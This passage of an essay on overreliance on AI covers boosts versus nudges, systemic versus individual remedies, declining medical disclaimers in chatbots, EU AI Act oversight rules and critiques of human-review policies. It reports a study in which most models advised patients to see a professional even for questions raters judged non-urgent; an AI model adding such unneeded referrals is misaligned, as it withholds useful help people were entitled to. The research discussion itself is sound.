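This reply is strongest against designers who choose which information or which answer people should see. But a designer who requires a check needs to know only that it does more good than harm, not which answers are wrong. A trial with planted errors can test whether the check does more good than harm. By Ahlstrom-Vij's reasoning, designers should have to run such a trial, because they can't rely on their own judgment of their work any more than users can rely on theirs.

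### Skills that go with the user

Designers can try to reduce people's weaknesses instead of working around them. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, distinguish nudges, which steer behavior, from boosts, which improve people's ability to decide for themselves. A nudge often stops working when the designer removes it, while a boost should leave people with a skill they can use later and elsewhere. A boost also avoids the objection from autonomy because it requires people's cooperation, since nobody can make them use what they have learned.

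A standard example is working out probabilities by counting people, which makes the answer easier to see. Suppose that 1 percent of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90 percent of cases but also gives a positive result for 9 percent of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and the test finds nine of them. It also flags about 89 of the 990 healthy people. Only nine of the 98 people with a positive result are ill, or about 9 percent, though many people think a positive result means the person is probably ill.

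Someone who has learned to count this way can also estimate how many of a program's warnings about an AI are false alarms.

The best argument for boosts is that a safeguard works only in the tool it is built into. Suppose a hospital's AI system has a check that catches half of its errors, but the doctors take 60 percent of their questions to ordinary chatbots with no check. If errors are equally common in both, the hospital's check catches only 20 percent of the errors the doctors encounter. A boost that taught doctors to catch one error in five wherever they asked their questions would catch just as many.

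Skills also matter when a system's designer wants to manipulate its users. In his slides for *Boosting good decisions*, Hertwig describes people's competences as a counterweight to "commercial nudging". A company that uses its chatbot to sell expensive hotel rooms has no reason to add a monitor that flags manipulation, but a customer who has learned to compare prices elsewhere still has some protection. Companies and governments that benefit from steering people may also prefer not to teach them such skills.

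The weakness of boosts is that people may not think to use a skill outside the setting where they learned it. Debiasing courses have had small effects on average, and Bahner and colleagues' engineering students did not even apply a lesson about one function of a machine to another function. The most promising boosts may therefore be narrow rules with an obvious trigger, such as looking up every legal citation before filing a brief. Hertwig sees boosts and nudges as complementary, and a tool can remind people of a rule they learned elsewhere.

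### Whether to change people or systems

Teaching people to protect themselves may suit the companies that create the risk. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2022) makes this argument about public policy in general. The i-frame treats a social problem as a matter of individual behavior, to be solved with better information, reminders or nudges. The s-frame focuses on the system in which people act, including laws, taxes and what companies may sell.

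Chater and Loewenstein had long worked on individual remedies, but wrote that "we now believe this was a mistake". They found the results "disappointingly modest". They were more concerned that such remedies drew attention and support away from systemic reform, and that companies had encouraged this. The oil company BP, for example, promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, which made climate change look like a problem caused by its customers' habits.

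An AI developer could similarly blame overreliance on users for not reading the warning that the system makes mistakes. A course for users costs the developer little and requires no change to the product.

This distinction differs from the one between vigilance and built-in safeguards. A forced pause is part of the tool, but it tries to change how an individual makes each decision, so Chater and Loewenstein would probably group it with courses and nudges. Systemic measures would include making developers liable for harmful errors, or having courts automatically check every citation in a brief. These could reduce the number of wrong answers that reach people, or catch those answers without relying on users' judgment.

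The journal published Chater and Loewenstein's article with many commentaries. One critic, who had led policy work in this field for over a decade, replied that the work was meant to bring behavioral research into existing policies, never to replace laws and taxes. Others agreed that nudges had disappointed, but doubted whether behavioral scientists had much to offer on systemic reform either. Hertwig (2023), in *The real cause of our complicity*, accepted the criticism of corporate influence and blamed the field's preoccupation with human weakness, arguing that companies can more easily blame their customers if researchers keep portraying people as irrational.

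Another commentator, Lamberton, proposed choosing between the two approaches based on who bears the consequences and whether people agree about what is desirable, in a table published with Chater and Loewenstein's article. Lamberton suggests nutrition labels for snacking, which mostly affects the snacker and on which tastes differ, and a ban on indoor smoking, which harms others. Exercise mostly affects the individual, but nearly everyone approves of it, so both nudges and bike lanes make sense.

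By the same reasoning, better information may be enough for someone asking a chatbot about restaurants, while a lawyer or doctor who uses AI on behalf of others should face required checks. Many cases fall between these. A parent asking about a child's rash, for example, makes a private decision, but the child bears the consequences.

### Who has a reason to slow users down

Developers compete for users, who can switch to another product. People in the meal experiment disliked the forced steps only mildly, but they had no rival tool to turn to. The benefits of a forced step are also hard to see in real use. If an AI is wrong once in 100 answers, the user sits through 99 pauses that could not have prevented an error, and may not notice the one that did. If only one developer added such pauses, it would probably lose some users, though it is hard to say how many.

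Developers have more reason to build checks that people like than checks that people dislike. A link to the source beside each claim makes a product more useful and makes errors easier to find. Hospitals and law firms have more reason to want checks that slow their staff down, because they may have to pay for mistakes. They can also require staff to use a particular tool, at least for official work.

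The main developers have offered ordinary users optional help. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic introduced learning modes for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that use questions and hints to guide users toward an answer. ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long conversations. Choosing a learning mode is a form of individual vigilance, since the mode helps only those who already want to think the problem through, and anyone in a hurry can return to the ordinary chat.

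Medical disclaimers are some evidence of what developers do when nobody requires a safeguard. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on medical questions and images, including 500 mammograms and 500 chest X-rays. The share of medical questions answered with a disclaimer fell from about 26 percent in 2022 to about 1 percent in 2025. Morton reports in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* that the researchers worried that without disclaimers, people might overestimate how reliable the answers are.

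*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) appears to contradict this. In July 2025, four models answered 227 real questions from patients, and 97 percent of the 908 answers indicated that the person should consult a medical professional. But the two studies measured different things. According to eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*, the first counted only statements that the AI was not qualified to give medical guidance, so advice to see a doctor did not count.

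The models' answers seldom included a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor, but they nearly always included advice to see one. The advice may be more useful than the disclaimer because it tells people what to do. But two raters had judged that 77 of the 227 questions were not urgent and that online advice was enough to begin with, and three of the four models still advised most of these patients to see a professional. The models did recommend urgent care more often for serious symptoms, which helps people decide how fast to act. But because almost every answer recommends seeing a professional, people can't use that recommendation to work out which answers to doubt.

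Results for medical images vary even more:

- In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which tested older models on children's hip X-rays, GPT-4o gave a disclaimer in 97 percent of its answers, Gemini in 77 percent and Claude in 60 percent.
- In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of back pain, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave a disclaimer with every answer to 25 written questions and with none of their answers to five questions about images.

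These differences suggest that a model's disclaimers depend heavily on the task and the wording of the question. None of the studies shows why disclaimers became rarer in the first study. Developers may have wanted to please users, or may have thought that better models needed fewer warnings. The loss may matter little, given how weak general warnings have been. But it shows that a voluntary safeguard can disappear from one version of a product to the next, even when users only have to read one extra sentence.

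If a rule required safeguards of every developer, none would have to fear losing users to a competitor with fewer safeguards. Lawmakers could limit the rule to uses where mistakes are serious, so that people wouldn't face a pause before getting something as minor as a restaurant recommendation.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for both individual vigilance and built-in safeguards. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, from deployers, the organizations that use them. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, credit scoring and border control.

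The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, weakened the duty to teach AI literacy and postponed the rules on human oversight.

| Provision | Requirement | Kind of remedy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers must support the AI literacy of staff and others who operate AI for them | Vigilance | Applies, in weaker form since July |
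| Article 14(4)(b) | High-risk systems must enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias | Mostly vigilance | Applies from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system |
| Article 14(5) | Two people must separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them | Built-in safeguard | Applies from December 2, 2027, with exemptions |

The literacy duty has applied since February 2025. It originally required organizations to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level. The European Union explained that the stricter duty did not suit every organization and burdened small companies in particular. An employer can probably comply by offering a reasonable course, even if it doesn't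 make anyone better at catching errors. The evidence so far suggests that few employers could have guaranteed such an improvement.

Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to override or stop a high-risk system, and "to remain aware" of the tendency to overrely on it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it requires awareness of automation bias but does not directly require reducing it. A provider might try to comply by adding a notice to the instructions, but a similar notice did not stop the students in Skitka's simulator from overrelying on their aid.

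Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice should not be enough, because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. They find several obstacles to enforcing this. The duty falls on the provider, while the deployer controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload. A court can't tell from a single mistake whether the overseer was biased, and people disagree about the right answer for some decisions, such as who deserves a job interview. Experts could look for indirect signs, such as time stamps showing that someone approved cases too quickly to have read them.

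They also warn that providers might push overseers to reject too much, since the law mentions overreliance but not underreliance. As a remedy, they suggest that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases.

Article 14(5) is much closer to a true safeguard. It covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This check is required even if everyone is sure the match is right.

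How much a second reviewer helps depends on how strongly the two reviewers' errors are correlated. Suppose each reviewer would confirm 30 percent of wrong matches. If their errors were independent, both would confirm only 9 percent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would confirm 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 20 percent. A fairly high correlation is plausible, because both reviewers see a face the system chose for its resemblance to the wanted person.

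The rule also increases underreliance. One objection is enough to reject a match, so if each reviewer wrongly rejected 10 percent of correct matches and their errors were independent, the pair would wrongly reject 19 percent. That may be acceptable when a false match could lead to an arrest. However, if national or EU lawmakers consider two reviewers disproportionate, they can drop the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do some of its worst damage.

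The postponement may leave further gaps. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. Providers can also declare that certain systems pose no significant risk, for instance because they only follow up on an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may still defer to such a system. In a study by Jones and colleagues, many participants gave up correct answers after talking with a chatbot, which supports this concern.

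Neither remedy does much for someone who asks a chatbot about a legal problem at home. The literacy duty covers an organization's staff and others who operate AI on its behalf, but not its customers. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which the Commission estimated make up just 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market.

### A reviewer who only appears to check

Requiring a person to review an AI's decisions could make matters worse. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly lack the ability to oversee algorithms in the way the policies assume. Reviewers often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and they sometimes override it when it is right. The policies therefore give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. They also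 let the vendor and the agency blame the reviewer who approved the decision when something goes wrong.

Poor review does harm in this way only if it changes what an agency adopts. Suppose an agency's existing procedure makes 10 errors in 100 cases, and a new algorithm makes 20. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of the algorithm's errors and introduces none reduces them to 14, which is better than using the algorithm alone. But if the agency would not have adopted the algorithm without the promise of review, the public is worse off by four errors in every 100 cases.

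Green's criticism applies fully to an official who has two minutes to approve an unexplained score, but less to reviewers who can examine the evidence themselves and whose results are measured, as in breast cancer screening. Many laws don't distinguish between these two kinds of review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in current American policy, from the White House's national framework to new state bills, and doubts that it ensures accountability.

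Green proposes giving institutions more responsibility for safeguards. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. This would take time, and a small town could hardly afford its own trial for every program it buys. Agencies could share results, though their reviewers would need similar training and workloads for one agency's results to be much use to another. The requirement would also change vendors' incentives, because they could sell to governments only if their checks caught errors in a test.
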